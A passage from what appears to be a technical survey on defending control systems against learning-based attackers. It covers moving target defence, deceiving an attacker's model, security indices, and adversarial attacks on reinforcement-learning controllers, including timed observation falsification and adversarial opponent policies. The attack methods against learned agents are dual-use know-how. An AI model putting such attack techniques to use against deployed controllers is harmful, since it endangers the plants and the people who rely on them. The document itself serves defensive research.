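If m is the average square of the false readings, the average square of this remainder settles at σ² + (â − a)² m. The detector raises an alarm if this average differs from σ² by more than a tolerance δ. In the long run, the attacker therefore stays undetected if the error in â is smaller than √(δ/m).

An attacker who estimates a by least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, succeeds with a probability of at least

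1 − 2 / (1 + δ/m)^(L/2).

With σ² = m = 1 and δ = 0.1, this minimum is 0.23 after 20 steps of listening, 0.82 after 50 and 0.98 after 100. In simulations with similar settings, an attacker who had listened for 8 steps did better than one who replayed a 20-step recording.

A tolerance of 0.01 would force the attacker to listen for about 960 steps to reach 0.98, but the detector would need a hundred times as many readings to keep the same false-alarm rate. Even with a tolerance of 0.1, the detector needs 800 readings to keep the false-alarm rate to about 5 per cent.

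Khojasteh and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the success of any learning method. If a could lie anywhere between −R and R with equal probability, the attacker's chance of success is at most

(I + 1) / log₂( R / √(δ/m) ),

where I is the number of bits that the observed traffic reveals about a. The limit is loose. In their own example, with R = 0.9, it allows a success rate of 0.69 for an attacker who has heard nothing, although guessing a = 0 would succeed only 37 per cent of the time.

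Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, ask instead how long the attacker can stay hidden. Each false reading gives the detector an average amount of evidence

C = (â − a)² m / (2σ²),

measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best detector adds up this evidence and stops when it is strong enough. To reach odds of 1/ε to one, it needs about ln(1/ε) / C steps. Least squares typically leaves a squared error of σ² / (Lm), which makes C equal to 1 / (2L) and the hidden time about

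2 L ln(1/ε).

For odds of a thousand to one, an attacker who listens for 100 steps stays hidden for about 1,400, and one who listens for 400 stays hidden for about 5,500. Hidden time grows in proportion to listening time, much as Rani and Franceschetti found for Bellman Deviation Detection. A real detector would take longer, because the ideal one has to know the attacker's estimate to weigh the evidence.

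### Signals that hamper the listener

The controller can add a "privacy-enhancing" signal to its commands to spoil the attacker's data. Unlike a watermark, this signal doesn't have to be secret, since the attacker sees every command. Khojasteh and colleagues tried random noise with variances of 9 and 16 on a plant whose disturbance had variance 1. For the same listening time, the attacker succeeded less often as the noise increased.

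This result is hard to reconcile with the formulas. Noise of variance 9 makes the mean square of the plant's readings about ten times larger, so a given error in â becomes ten times easier to detect. But the larger movements also give the attacker better data, which makes the squared error in â ten times smaller. The two effects cancel, which is why m does not appear in the formula for hidden time. Khojasteh and colleagues warn that strong noise can speed up the attacker's learning.

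They also give a condition under which an added signal provably lowers their upper limit on deception. Let z be the predictable part of the next reading, a xₖ + uₖ, and s the total effect of the added signal on it. The condition is that

E[ s² + 2sz ] < 0,

so the signal must on average make the plant move less. Independent noise never meets this condition, because the average of sz is then zero and s² is positive. A signal that cancels a third of z does meet it. In a numerical example, a signal of this kind reduced deception but made control more expensive.

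Rangi and colleagues give the opposite advice. They show that, for a given error in the attacker's model, quick detection requires energetic commands, because the error is hard to see when the plant barely moves. A defender would therefore like the plant to move little while the attacker is listening and more once the attack starts, but doesn't know when the attacker stops listening and begins the attack.

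### Changing the plant or the controller at random

Moving target defence makes the attacker's knowledge go out of date. In the simplest of three designs by Griffioen and colleagues, the plant switches at random among a fixed set of modes, each with its own dynamics. The attacker may know the set, but only the defender knows which mode is active. With a well-chosen set of modes, the defender can both detect an attack and identify the falsified sensors.

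Switching between controllers can leave an eavesdropper with an error that never disappears. Suppose a controller corrects deviations in the water level, and the attacker sees only the readings. A cautious controller leaves 0.6 of a deviation after each step, and an aggressive one leaves 0.2. The defender chooses between them by tossing a fair coin at every step. An attacker who fits a single number to the readings gets 0.4, and more data doesn't change that estimate. The attacker's model is therefore wrong by 0.2 at every step. A detector with access to the coin tosses gains about 0.024 natural-log units of evidence per step from this error, so it reaches odds of a thousand to one after roughly 290 steps, however long the attacker has listened.

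The advantage of switching controllers depends on what the attacker sees and assumes. An attacker who suspects two modes can fit two numbers instead of one, and the only unknown is then the result of the current coin toss. If the attacker also sees the commands, switching can even help them. A fixed controller always gives the same command at the same level, so a passive listener cannot separate the effect of the command from that of the level. When two controllers give different commands at the same level, the attacker can compare the results to learn what the pump does. The defender has to change the plant itself to counter such an attacker.

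Changing the plant can make it run worse. Griffioen and colleagues avoid this by attaching an extra system with its own sensors and randomly changing dynamics. For the tank, this could be a small side vessel, fed through a valve whose opening changes secretly. An attacker who raises the tank's level also disturbs the side vessel, by an amount that depends on the valve's current opening. The attacker then has to falsify the side vessel's reading without knowing what it should be. The tank's controller stays the same, so its performance does not suffer.

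An attacker can still learn something about the valve from the side vessel's readings, so Griffioen and colleagues' third design adds a random distortion to the extra sensors. The distortion is almost zero in normal operation and grows large when the plant leaves its normal range. An attacker who has already disturbed the plant therefore receives confusing data when accurate data would help most.

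### What unpredictability costs

Random switching means using controllers that are not the best available. Suppose controller i has a running cost Jᵢ and the defender uses it with probability pᵢ. One way to balance cost against unpredictability is to minimise

Σ pᵢ Jᵢ + τ Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy, a measure of how hard the choice is to predict, and τ sets how much cost the defender will accept for it. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the minimum a small shift of probability from one controller to another must change nothing. This requires Jᵢ + τ (ln pᵢ + 1) to have the same value for every controller, which gives

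pᵢ = exp(−Jᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(−Jⱼ/τ).

For three controllers with costs of 10, 11 and 13 and τ = 2, the exponentials are in the ratio 1 : 0.607 : 0.223. Dividing by their sum, 1.830, gives shares of about 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The mean cost is 10.70, and the entropy is 0.953 nats, or 1.37 bits.

| τ | Shares | Mean cost | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 / 0.12 / 0.002 | 10.13 | 0.55 bits |
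| 2 | 0.55 / 0.33 / 0.12 | 10.70 | 1.37 bits |
| 10 | 0.38 / 0.34 / 0.28 | 11.18 | 1.57 bits |

Three controllers can provide at most 1.58 bits of unpredictability, so raising τ from 2 to 10 adds 0.48 to the cost and gains little. The number of bits also doesn't measure how different the controllers are. If two controllers are nearly identical, switching between them is just as unpredictable, but an attacker who guesses the wrong one makes hardly any error.

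### Switching too fast

The mean cost above assumes that each controller runs long enough to settle. If the defender switches sooner, the system can become unstable even though every controller is stable by itself.

Suppose a system has two connected tanks and two controllers. Controller A removes any error in the second tank without side effects, but when it removes an error in the first tank, it creates one twice as large in the second. Controller B does the same with the tanks reversed. Either controller alone clears every error within two steps. But if they alternate at every step, starting with A, an error of 0.1 metres in the first tank becomes 0.2 in the second, then 0.4 in the first, and keeps doubling. If each controller runs for two steps before the switch, the error disappears.

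A system's dwell time is how long it stays in one mode. Suppose that in every mode, an error after t steps is at most M ρᵗ times its original size, where M allows for initial growth and ρ is the factor by which the bound shrinks each step. Errors are sure to shrink from one switch to the next if the dwell time exceeds ln M / ln(1/ρ). With M = 2 and ρ = 0.9, this threshold is 6.6, so seven steps are enough.

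*Learn and Control while Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort, 2022) addresses the harder case in which the controller doesn't know the plant and switches among subsets of its actuators while learning. The algorithm keeps what it has learned about the plant when it changes subsets. It enforces a minimum average dwell time to keep the state bounded, and for moving target defence it switches as often as that limit allows. Every subset must be able to control the plant, and the algorithm needs an initial stabilising controller.

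Performance is measured by regret, the extra cost compared with a controller that knows the plant. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, regret over T steps is at most √T + n√T, where n is the number of switches. This bound guarantees that the average regret per step approaches zero only if n grows more slowly than √T, so a defender who switches at a steady rate loses the guarantee.

Long dwell times also help the attacker. In the earlier example with factors of 0.6 and 0.2, an eavesdropper who already knows both factors can identify the active one with odds of a thousand to one after about 55 to 85 steps. To prevent this, the defender has to switch sooner, but the dwell time must still be long enough to keep the plant stable. Some plants may have no dwell time that meets both requirements.

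### Camouflage while the defender is learning

An eavesdropper can learn as much from a controller's training trials as the controller does. *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems* (Mukherjee and Adetola, 2021) proposes a way to hide the plant's dynamics during training, even though the defender does not know them either.

The defender adds a hidden signal ψ at an actuator inside the plant, where the attacker can't see or alter it. The signal depends on the state and changes over time, and the plant becomes

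dx/dt = Ax + B(u + ψ).

The attacker sees x and u but not ψ, so it attributes the effect of ψ to the plant's own dynamics. The defender measures ψ and includes it as a separate term in the learning equations. Mukherjee and Adetola prove that the algorithm still learns the best controller for the original plant without ψ. The algorithm needs more data because it has more unknowns to determine, 26 instead of 18 for a plant with four state variables and two commands.

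Suppose a deviation x in a tank's level normally fades at a rate of 0.1x per minute, and the hidden signal adds 0.06x, so the attacker concludes that deviations fade at only 0.04x. After training, the defender removes the signal. If the attacker then adds a constant flow that would raise the level by q per minute, the level settles q/0.1 = 10q higher. The attacker's model predicts a rise of q/0.04 = 25q, so the attacker subtracts 25q from the reported level, which falls by 15q.

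In this tank, a hidden signal stronger than 0.1x would make deviations grow instead of fade. Mukherjee and Adetola suggest using a simulator or old records to check that the plant will stay within bounds, but a defender who doesn't know the plant may have only the records. The method also assumes that the attacker listens during training and then stops. Normal operation provides less information than training, but a patient attacker could still use it to correct their model.

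### Steering the attacker to a poor attack

A defender who does know the plant can choose what the attacker learns. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who uses data from the plant to learn the attack that disturbs the plant most for a given effort. The attack has the form Kx, where x is the plant's deviation from its target and K is a matrix of gains. While the attacker gathers data, the defender adds a feedback signal Λx, which changes the plant's apparent dynamics. Any method that learns the best attack from these data will learn the best attack on the altered plant, so the defender can predict the result without knowing which method the attacker uses.

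With a single variable, the calculation is short. Let deviations fade at rate α, and let the attacker value disturbance at q and effort at r. The best attack gain is

K = α − √(α² − q/r).

With α = 1 and q/r = 0.5, K is 0.293. If the added feedback raises α to 3 while the attacker is learning, K is only 0.085, because pushing a plant that recovers quickly achieves little. The defender then removes the feedback. Starting from a deviation of 1, the total squared deviation is 0.5 without an attack, 0.707 with the best attack and 0.546 with the one the attacker learned. The deception therefore removes 78 per cent of the squared deviation that the best attack would add.

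In larger systems, Fotiadis and colleagues choose Λ by minimising the squared distance between the learned gains and a harmless target, usually zero, plus a penalty on large values of Λ. They tested the method on a model of the ADMIRE aircraft, with an attacker who controls two of its seven actuators. In the main case, the deception reduced nine of the ten attack gains to between 0.5 and 27 per cent of their original values, and the tenth to 94 per cent. Two published learning algorithms converged to the attack the defender had predicted.

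The effect on the aircraft depended on how strong the original attack was. The table shows the total squared deviation for attackers who place different weights on their own effort. A lower weight means a more aggressive attack.

| Weight on effort | Original attack | Attack learned under deception |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unstable | 0.00795 |
| 0.4 | 0.02284 | 0.00792 |
| 0.6 | 0.00823 | 0.00791 |
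| 0.8 | 0.00806 | 0.00791 |

At a weight of 0.6, the main case, making the attack gains much smaller reduced the deviation by only 4 per cent because the original attack did little harm. At 0.4 the reduction was 65 per cent, and at 0.2 the deception prevented an attack that would have made the aircraft unstable. The deception also worked when the attacker's weights differed from those the defender had assumed.

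The defender has to apply the feedback while the attacker is collecting data and remove it afterwards, so the defender needs some idea of when the collection happens. An attacker who keeps learning during the attack will discover the true dynamics.

### Random alarm thresholds

A defender can also keep changing the detector's threshold. In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021), the defender draws a new threshold at random for each period. The attacker knows the plant, the detector and the possible thresholds, but not which threshold is in use. A bolder attack does more damage if the threshold is high, but if the threshold is low, the detector catches the attack and it achieves nothing.

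Suppose a defender can use a low threshold, with a loss of 4 per period from false alarms, or a high one, with a loss of 1. The largest attack that stays below the low threshold does damage of 2, and the largest that stays below the high threshold does 6. The defender's total loss is 4 + 2 = 6 with a fixed low threshold and 1 + 6 = 7 with a fixed high one. If the defender uses the high threshold a third of the time, the larger attack goes undetected only then, so it does 6 × 1/3 = 2 on average, no more than the smaller attack. The average loss from false alarms is 3, so the total is 5, less than with either fixed threshold.

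This calculation assumes that an attack is certain. Umsonst and colleagues also allow for several kinds of attacker, and for no attacker, and prove when random switching is worthwhile. The extra false-alarm cost of using the second-highest threshold instead of the highest must not exceed the expected damage from the boldest attack. In the example, the extra cost is 3 and the bold attack does damage of 6, so switching is worthwhile only if the probability of an attack is at least 50 per cent. If the bold attack did damage of 600, a probability of 0.5 per cent would be enough.

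When switching is worthwhile, linear programming finds the best probabilities. Umsonst and colleagues checked the results numerically on a four-tank process model with a chi-squared detector. The detector is outside the control loop, so changing its threshold doesn't affect how well the tanks run. The analysis assumes that each attack ends before the next change of threshold and that the attacker gains nothing from a detected attack.

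### If the attacker learns the rule or the seed

Software usually draws random settings from a pseudo-random generator, which computes a long sequence from one starting number, the seed. Griffioen and colleagues compare the seed to a cryptographic key. An attacker who obtains it and knows the generator can compute every later setting, so the moving target becomes equivalent to an ordinary plant whose model the attacker knows.

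Knowing only the probabilities helps an attacker much less. In the example with three controllers, an attacker who always guesses the most common one is right 55 per cent of the time, but five times in a row only 5 per cent of the time. The attacker in Umsonst and colleagues' work can calculate the probabilities from the start, so learning them gives no further advantage.

Regular timing can also make a defence predictable. BALLAST (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei et al., 2026), an industrial design, changes the network addresses of a plant's controllers to hide them from intruders. With 32 possible addresses, a blind guess is right 3.1 per cent of the time. An attacker who learns when addresses change, and that each device stays in its own part of the network, can guess much more accurately. BALLAST therefore randomly varies the time between changes by up to 25 per cent, within limits of two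 and ten minutes, and keeps devices in the same part of the network for at most every other change.

Changing addresses can endanger the plant if a command gets lost. BALLAST lets messages in transit arrive before it withdraws the old address. It also uses a digital twin, a learned model of the plant, to predict the physical effect of each address change, and blocks any that would take a tank level or the water's acidity outside set limits. Because false training data could corrupt the twin, a separate calculation checks whether the change in each tank's volume matches the flows in and out.

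In 50 runs based on the SWaT water-treatment testbed, BALLAST reduced the success of an intruder's network scans by 85 per cent, and no run broke the safety limits. A comparable learned defence caused five violations, and a simpler threshold-based defence caused one. With no violations in 50 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, so the experiment cannot show that BALLAST is safer than the simpler method. Changing network addresses also does not change the plant's dynamics, so an intruder who can already read the traffic between controller and pump can keep learning how the tank responds.

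## Finding the most exploitable sensors, actuators and moments

Even an attacker with a perfect model of the plant can misuse only the devices they control. Few operators can protect every sensor, pump and valve equally well, so it helps to know which devices an attacker could misuse while controlling the fewest others. With a learned controller, it also helps to know when a false reading would do the most harm.

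*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses the number of devices an attacker must compromise as a stand-in for the likelihood of an attack. The defender has to estimate the damage separately. In the paper's example of seven connected tanks, the operator measures the level in tank 1 but judges performance by the level in tank 6. An attack that disturbs tank 6 and barely affects tank 1 could do a lot of damage before it was detected.

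### Perfectly undetectable attacks and the security index

Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues (2018), in *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability*, use a linear model of the attacked plant:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B [ u(k) + aᵘ(k) ]

y(k) = C x(k) + aʸ(k)

Here x is the state, u the commands and y the readings, while aᵘ and aʸ are what the attacker adds to the commands and readings. The attack is perfectly undetectable if y is exactly what it would have been without the attack. In a linear plant, the effect of the attack simply adds to normal behaviour. If e is the part of the state that the attack alone causes, then e starts at zero and must satisfy

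e(k+1) = A e(k) + B aᵘ(k)

0 = C e(k) + aʸ(k).

The security index δ(i) of actuator i is the smallest number of devices that must have nonzero attack signals, including i, for these equations to hold. The attacker cannot alter protected sensors, such as those with authenticated messages, so their entries in aʸ are always zero. If no set of devices meets these conditions, the index is infinite.

An attack on sensors alone never meets this definition, because if aᵘ is zero, e stays at zero, and then aʸ must be zero too. The index therefore leaves out attackers who only falsify readings and rely on the controller's response to cause the damage. An older index covers some of them by letting e start at any value, so the readings only have to fit some possible starting state. For example, an attacker could subtract half a metre from every level reading, starting with the first, and the readings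 would fit a tank that started half a metre lower.

A rank test shows whether a given set of devices is enough to cancel actuator i's effect on the readings. The test uses a matrix in which each column describes how a signal injected at one device in the set appears in the readings. The set is enough exactly when removing i's column leaves the rank of the matrix unchanged, because the other devices can then reproduce i's effect and so cancel it.

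### The index of the pump

For the water tank, let h be the level and p the pump's flow, measured in metres of level per step. With u for the pump command and v for the drain command,

h(k+1) = h(k) + p(k) − v(k)

p(k+1) = u(k).

Both level sensors measure h. The flow is a separate state because Milošević and colleagues require B to have full column rank, which rules out two actuators with identical effects on the state.

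If an attacker misuses only the pump, the level changes and both sensors show it. If they also falsify one sensor, the other still shows the change. But an attacker who controls both the pump and the drain valve can add 0.1 metres per step to the pump command and, one step later, drain an extra 0.1 metres per step. The level never changes, so the pump's index is 2. Adding level sensors does not help, because there is no change for them to measure.

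A meter on the pump's flow would show the extra 0.1 metres, so the attacker would have to falsify that reading too. Two devices are no longer enough, because an attack using the pump and valve would show up in the meter reading, and one using the pump and meter would show up in the level. The index is now 3, or infinite if the meter is protected.

This attack wastes water and electricity, but it doesn't flood anything. To hide an overflow, the attacker must falsify every level sensor and misuse an actuator. The table gives the number of devices needed for each purpose.

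| Sensors | Index of pump | Index of drain valve | Devices needed to hide an overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two level sensors | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Five level sensors | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Two level sensors and a flow meter | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two level sensors and a protected flow meter | Infinite | 3 | 3 |
| Two level sensors, one of them protected | 2 | 2 | Impossible |
| One protected level sensor and a protected flow meter | Infinite | Infinite | Impossible |

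Protecting the flow meter doesn't prevent a hidden overflow, because the attacker can still falsify both level readings and keep the drain valve shut when the controller orders it open. Protecting a level sensor does prevent one, although it leaves both indices at 2. An operator mainly worried about flooding should therefore protect a level sensor first, even though the flow meter is the better choice by the index.

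These counts assume that the drain can carry all the extra water, nobody measures the outflow, and all devices are equally hard to compromise. They also assume that the attacker knows the plant exactly. In Milošević and colleagues' simulation of two vehicles, an attacker who assumed one coefficient was 0.11 when it was 0.10 left a visible error in the readings.

### Large plants

Software can find the index by testing all sets of one device, then all sets of two, and so on. In a plant with 40 devices, about 212 million sets of ten contain a given actuator. Milošević and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They show that a fast method could also be used to find the solution with the fewest nonzero entries to a set of linear equations, a problem already known to be hard.

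The index can also change abruptly. In one of their examples, an actuator affects a protected sensor only through a coefficient of 0.01, and the actuator's index is infinite. If the coefficient drops to zero, the index is 1.

They therefore propose a robust index that depends only on which parts of the plant affect which others. It treats the plant as a network with arrows from each actuator to the state it drives, from state to state, and from states to sensors. An attacker who enters the network at actuator i has to block every path from there to a sensor. The attacker can block a path at a compromised sensor, or at a state that another compromised actuator drives directly, by cancelling whatever arrives there. The robust index is the smallest number of blocks needed to cut every path, plus one for actuator i itself. Finding it is a minimum-cut problem, which software solves quickly even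 for large networks. The method assumes that each actuator drives one state and each sensor measures one.

For the tank's pump, the drain valve blocks the only path at the level, so the robust index is 2, the same as the exact index. The drain valve's exact index is also 2, but its robust index is 3 because the pump drives the flow and affects the level only indirectly, so the attacker has to block both level sensors. These three devices are enough in every plant with the same layout, including one in which the pipe from the pump is shut, so the pump cannot replace the drained water. Each additional level sensor raises the drain valve's robust index by one but does not change its exact index.

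The robust index is never lower than the exact one. A low robust index is therefore a definite warning, but a high one doesn't guarantee safety against an attacker who knows the plant. A high robust index is more reassuring against an attacker who knows only the layout, because the number of sensors that attacker must falsify to be certain of leaving no trace is at least the index minus one.

Milošević and colleagues tested both indices on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard power grid model with five generators. In normal operation, Generator 3 was the second most secure by the exact index. When its part of the grid was disconnected from the rest, its exact index fell to 2, while its robust index remained at 6. The robust index took less than 0.01 seconds to compute, whereas the time for the exact index grew exponentially with the number of sensors.

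Gracy, Milošević and Sandberg (2020) prove in *Actuator Security Index for Structured Systems* that an actuator's index is the same for almost all values of the plant's coefficients. They compute this typical value from paths through the layout that share no point. If some largest possible collection of such paths from the compromised devices to the sensors leaves out actuator i, the other devices can mask its effect on the sensors. In the tank, all paths from the pump and the drain valve to the sensors pass through the level, so the largest collection has one path. That path can start at either actuator and leave out the other, so both have an index of 2. The typical value ignores rare exceptions such as the shut pipe. The method still has to check sets of devices one by one.

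An operator who doesn't even know the layout can compute the index from recorded commands and readings. Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025), in *Security Index from Input/Output Data*, prove that the result equals the exact index if the commands varied enough. For the tank, their condition requires at least 17 recorded steps. A controller that holds the level for hours provides little useful data, so records from training may be better. The proof assumes noise-free readings, which real sensors don't provide, and the search is still slow. An eavesdropper with the same records could compute the same index.

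### Where to add sensors

Adding a sensor never lowers an actuator's index. An unprotected sensor raises it by at most one, because the attacker can compromise the new sensor too, while a protected sensor can raise it by more. Adding an actuator never raises the index and may lower it, because the attacker could use the new actuator to cancel the effects of an attack. For example, a second drain valve might keep the tank safe if the first one jams, but it could also make an attack easier to hide.

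Milošević and colleagues identify locations where a new sensor is certain to raise an actuator's robust index. These are the states that the actuator can affect without going through a state that another actuator drives directly. For the pump, the only such state is its own flow, because the drain valve drives the level. An unprotected sensor there raises the index by exactly one, and a protected sensor makes it infinite.

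In a large plant, a greedy method can choose the locations by repeatedly adding the sensor that helps the most actuators. For a fixed number of protected sensors, the result is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible. For example, if the best choice would make the robust index infinite for 20 actuators, the greedy choice does so for at least 13.

Improving the robust index usually improved the exact index too. In the power grid model, placing a protected sensor at any suitable location for Generator 2 raised that generator's exact index by at least three in all four configurations tested. The robust index became infinite, but the exact index stayed finite.

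### The moments that matter

The security index depends on the plant and its sensors, regardless of the controller's policy, and is the same at every moment. When an attacker falsifies observations to mislead a learned policy, however, the damage depends on what the policy would otherwise have done at that moment.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed this with an early timed attack. For a policy that gives each action a probability, they measure how critical a state s is by

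c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s).

The attacker falsifies the observation only when c(s) reaches a chosen threshold. In Pong, this happens when the paddle has to move to reach the ball. If the controller learns Q-values, the attacker first converts them to probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T), where the temperature T sets how strongly differences in Q affect the probabilities.

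Tests of the attack covered five Atari games and two kinds of controller, DQN, which learns a Q-function, and A3C, which learns a policy directly. The false images changed each pixel by less than 1 per cent of the brightness range. On average, falsifying 25 per cent of the observations reduced the score as much as falsifying all of them. A defence that relies on attackers falsifying many observations therefore gives less protection than it seems to.

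A defender can use the same measure to find the moments that need the most protection, but the choice of T affects the result. The table shows the measure for the three-level tank, with the signs reversed because the Q-values are costs.

| Level | Gap between best and worst Q-value | c with T = 1 | c with T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| High | 20 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

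With T = 1, the value Lin and colleagues used for their games, the middle and high levels look almost equally critical, although the worst action loses four times as much value at the high level. The probabilities have the same weakness when a policy is very confident, because c is 1 everywhere if the policy always chooses one action with certainty. The gap in Q-values, which WocaR uses to weight its training penalty, is a better guide when reliable estimates are available.

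Even that gap can mislead, because the attacker may not be able to cause the worst action. The Q-function attack, one of four that Xiong and colleagues used to test their defence, considers only the false observations within the attacker's budget and picks the one that leads to the action with the worst Q-value in the true state. If the attacker can shift the tank's reading by only one level, the largest loss from a single false reading is 3 at the low level, 5 at the middle and 4 at the high level, so the middle level becomes the most critical.

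### Attacks that plan ahead

A ranking based on single mistakes can also miss a sequence of errors that leads to disaster. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that timed attacks like the one above sometimes fail to cause the worst outcome, because they push the policy away from its preferred action without accounting for where the new action leads. In one of their grid worlds, the routes to the best and worst outcomes share a step, so an attacker who disturbs every step can prevent the worst outcome. In another, the worst outcome requires one particular wrong action, and the timed attack produces a different one.

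Their own attack first trains a policy that seeks the lowest reward, then falsifies observations so that the controller imitates that policy. The attack produced the lowest rewards in the vast majority of their tests on Atari games and simulated robots.

Planning ahead changes what a defender should protect. Suppose the tank starts at the middle level, the attacker can shift readings by one level, and the defender can prevent false readings at only one level. Without protection, the worst total cost is 21. Protecting the high level reduces that cost only to 16, because the attacker can make the controller drain the tank and then keep it low. Protecting the middle level reduces the cost to zero, because the controller holds the water there and the tank never reaches the other levels.

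### Ranking the inputs

The Q-function attack can also rank sensors. The defender lets the attack change one reading at a time and averages the resulting loss over many recorded observations. Xiong and colleagues point out that this attack needs only a policy, a Q-function and observations from normal operation. The defender can therefore rank the sensors without running the plant under attack. If the controller has no Q-function, the defender can learn one from normal operation.

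Suppose the tank's learned controller sets the pump speed, in per cent, to

50 + 40 (2 − 0.9 L₁ − 0.1 L₂),

where L₁ and L₂ are the two level readings in metres. Lowering L₁ by half a metre raises the speed by 18 percentage points, but the same change to L₂ raises it by only 2. The sensors are identical and measure the same water, yet the first is much more useful to an attacker.

Testing one input at a time can miss attacks that combine several inputs. If the controller acts on the higher of two equal readings, lowering only one has no effect, but lowering both can cause an overflow. The defender also needs to test pairs or larger groups, and the number of sets grows as rapidly as it does for the security index.

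### Acting on the ranking and repeating it

A defender can combine these rankings with estimates of damage to decide where to authenticate readings, cross-check sensors or limit commands first. They need to recalculate the rankings after each change, because an attacker will look for the next easiest route. In the tank example, protecting the flow meter blocks the attack through the pump but not the one through the drain valve and the two level sensors.

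Retraining can move a policy's weak points even if the plant stays the same. The two readings in the pump-speed formula are almost equal in normal operation, so weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would produce nearly the same commands as 0.9 and 0.1. Both pairs would perform about equally well in training, and a second run could make L₂ the more influential sensor. The authentication the operator bought for L₁ would then protect the less influential reading.

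Changing the costs can have a similar effect. If the operator raises the cost of a shortage in the three-level tank from 4 to 12 per step, the worst action at the middle level changes from filling to draining, so the most harmful false reading there changes from "low" to "high".

Vulnerability also depends on the training algorithm. DQN controllers were more vulnerable than A3C controllers in most of the games that Lin and colleagues tested, but not in Pong. They compared only overall vulnerability, so their results do not show whether the same moments were critical for both types of controller.

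The security index needs recalculating only when the plant, its devices or their protection changes. The rankings of moments and inputs need recalculating after every retraining, and at regular intervals if the controller keeps learning while it runs.

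## Limiting and cross-checking what the controller observes

A defender who knows which readings an attacker could exploit most can make the controller depend less on them or check them against others. The simplest way to reduce dependence on a reading is to remove it. An experiment with simulated robots measured the benefits and drawbacks of doing this.

### Hiding the opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who controls a second robot that plays against the victim but cannot falsify anything the victim observes. The attacker can watch the victim act as often as they like but can't see its network's weights. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that beats it, as with attacks on observations.

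The victims were published policies that had trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps against old versions of their opponents. They played four games: a football penalty shootout, sumo wrestling between humanoids, sumo wrestling between four-legged "ants", and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The attacker's policies trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victims' training.

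In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker's blocker stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the falls.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the blocker was winning by influencing what the runner saw. They masked the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a constant, typical starting position, and changed nothing else. The table shows how often the blocker won.

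| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Trained to attack this runner | 86% | 1% |

Masking therefore turned a runner that lost 86 per cent of its matches against the attacker into one that won 99 per cent. But against a normal blocker, its win rate fell from 53 to 22 per cent. On these figures, masking raises the runner's overall win rate only if it faces the attacker's blocker in more than about 27 per cent of matches. The other games showed a similar pattern.

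Gleave and colleagues point out that an ideal decision-maker never does worse by having more information. The runner does worse because training has taught it to react badly to positions it rarely encounters. The masked runner also benefited because the attacker had trained against an unmasked runner. An attacker that trained against the masked runner couldn't mislead it by posing, but could still get in its way.

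A policy may also be more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of the values it observes. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 of the values the victim observes in humanoid sumo and 15 in ant sumo. The attacker won much less often in ant sumo, which fits this idea. However, the four-legged ant is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of values.

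Further training is an alternative to masking. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner against the attacker's blocker, that blocker's wins fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. A runner that trained against only this blocker lost its ability to play against a normal one. Training against both worked better, although the normal blocker's wins still rose from 48 to 57 per cent. Repeating the attack then produced new blockers that beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first had beaten the original. These blockers won by tripping the runner instead of confusing it, so the retraining may have protected against one kind of attack but not the other.

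### Charging for information

A controller can also keep a sensor but use less of what it measures. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, add a price for information to the reward. An encoder turns each observation s into a summary z, and the policy sees only z. A second network predicts the next summary from the current one and the action. The controller maximises the total of

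r + λ [ log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′) ],

where r is the ordinary reward, m the predicted probability of the next summary, φ the probability that the encoder produces it from the next observation, and λ the price per bit. The controller pays only for information it could not have predicted.

Suppose the water tank's encoder passes on the exact level (low, middle or high), so φ is 1, and the prediction gives "middle" a probability of 0.9 and the other levels 0.05 each. A reading of "middle" takes log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits, and either of the others takes 4.3 bits. If these probabilities are accurate, the average is 0.57 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if all three levels are equally likely. The controller can use fewer bits by passing on less detail or by keeping the tank in conditions where the next level is easy to predict.

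Eysenbach and colleagues saw this second effect in simulated driving. Controllers with a tight information limit overtook less and stayed farther behind the car in front, because driving close to other cars requires precise information about them.

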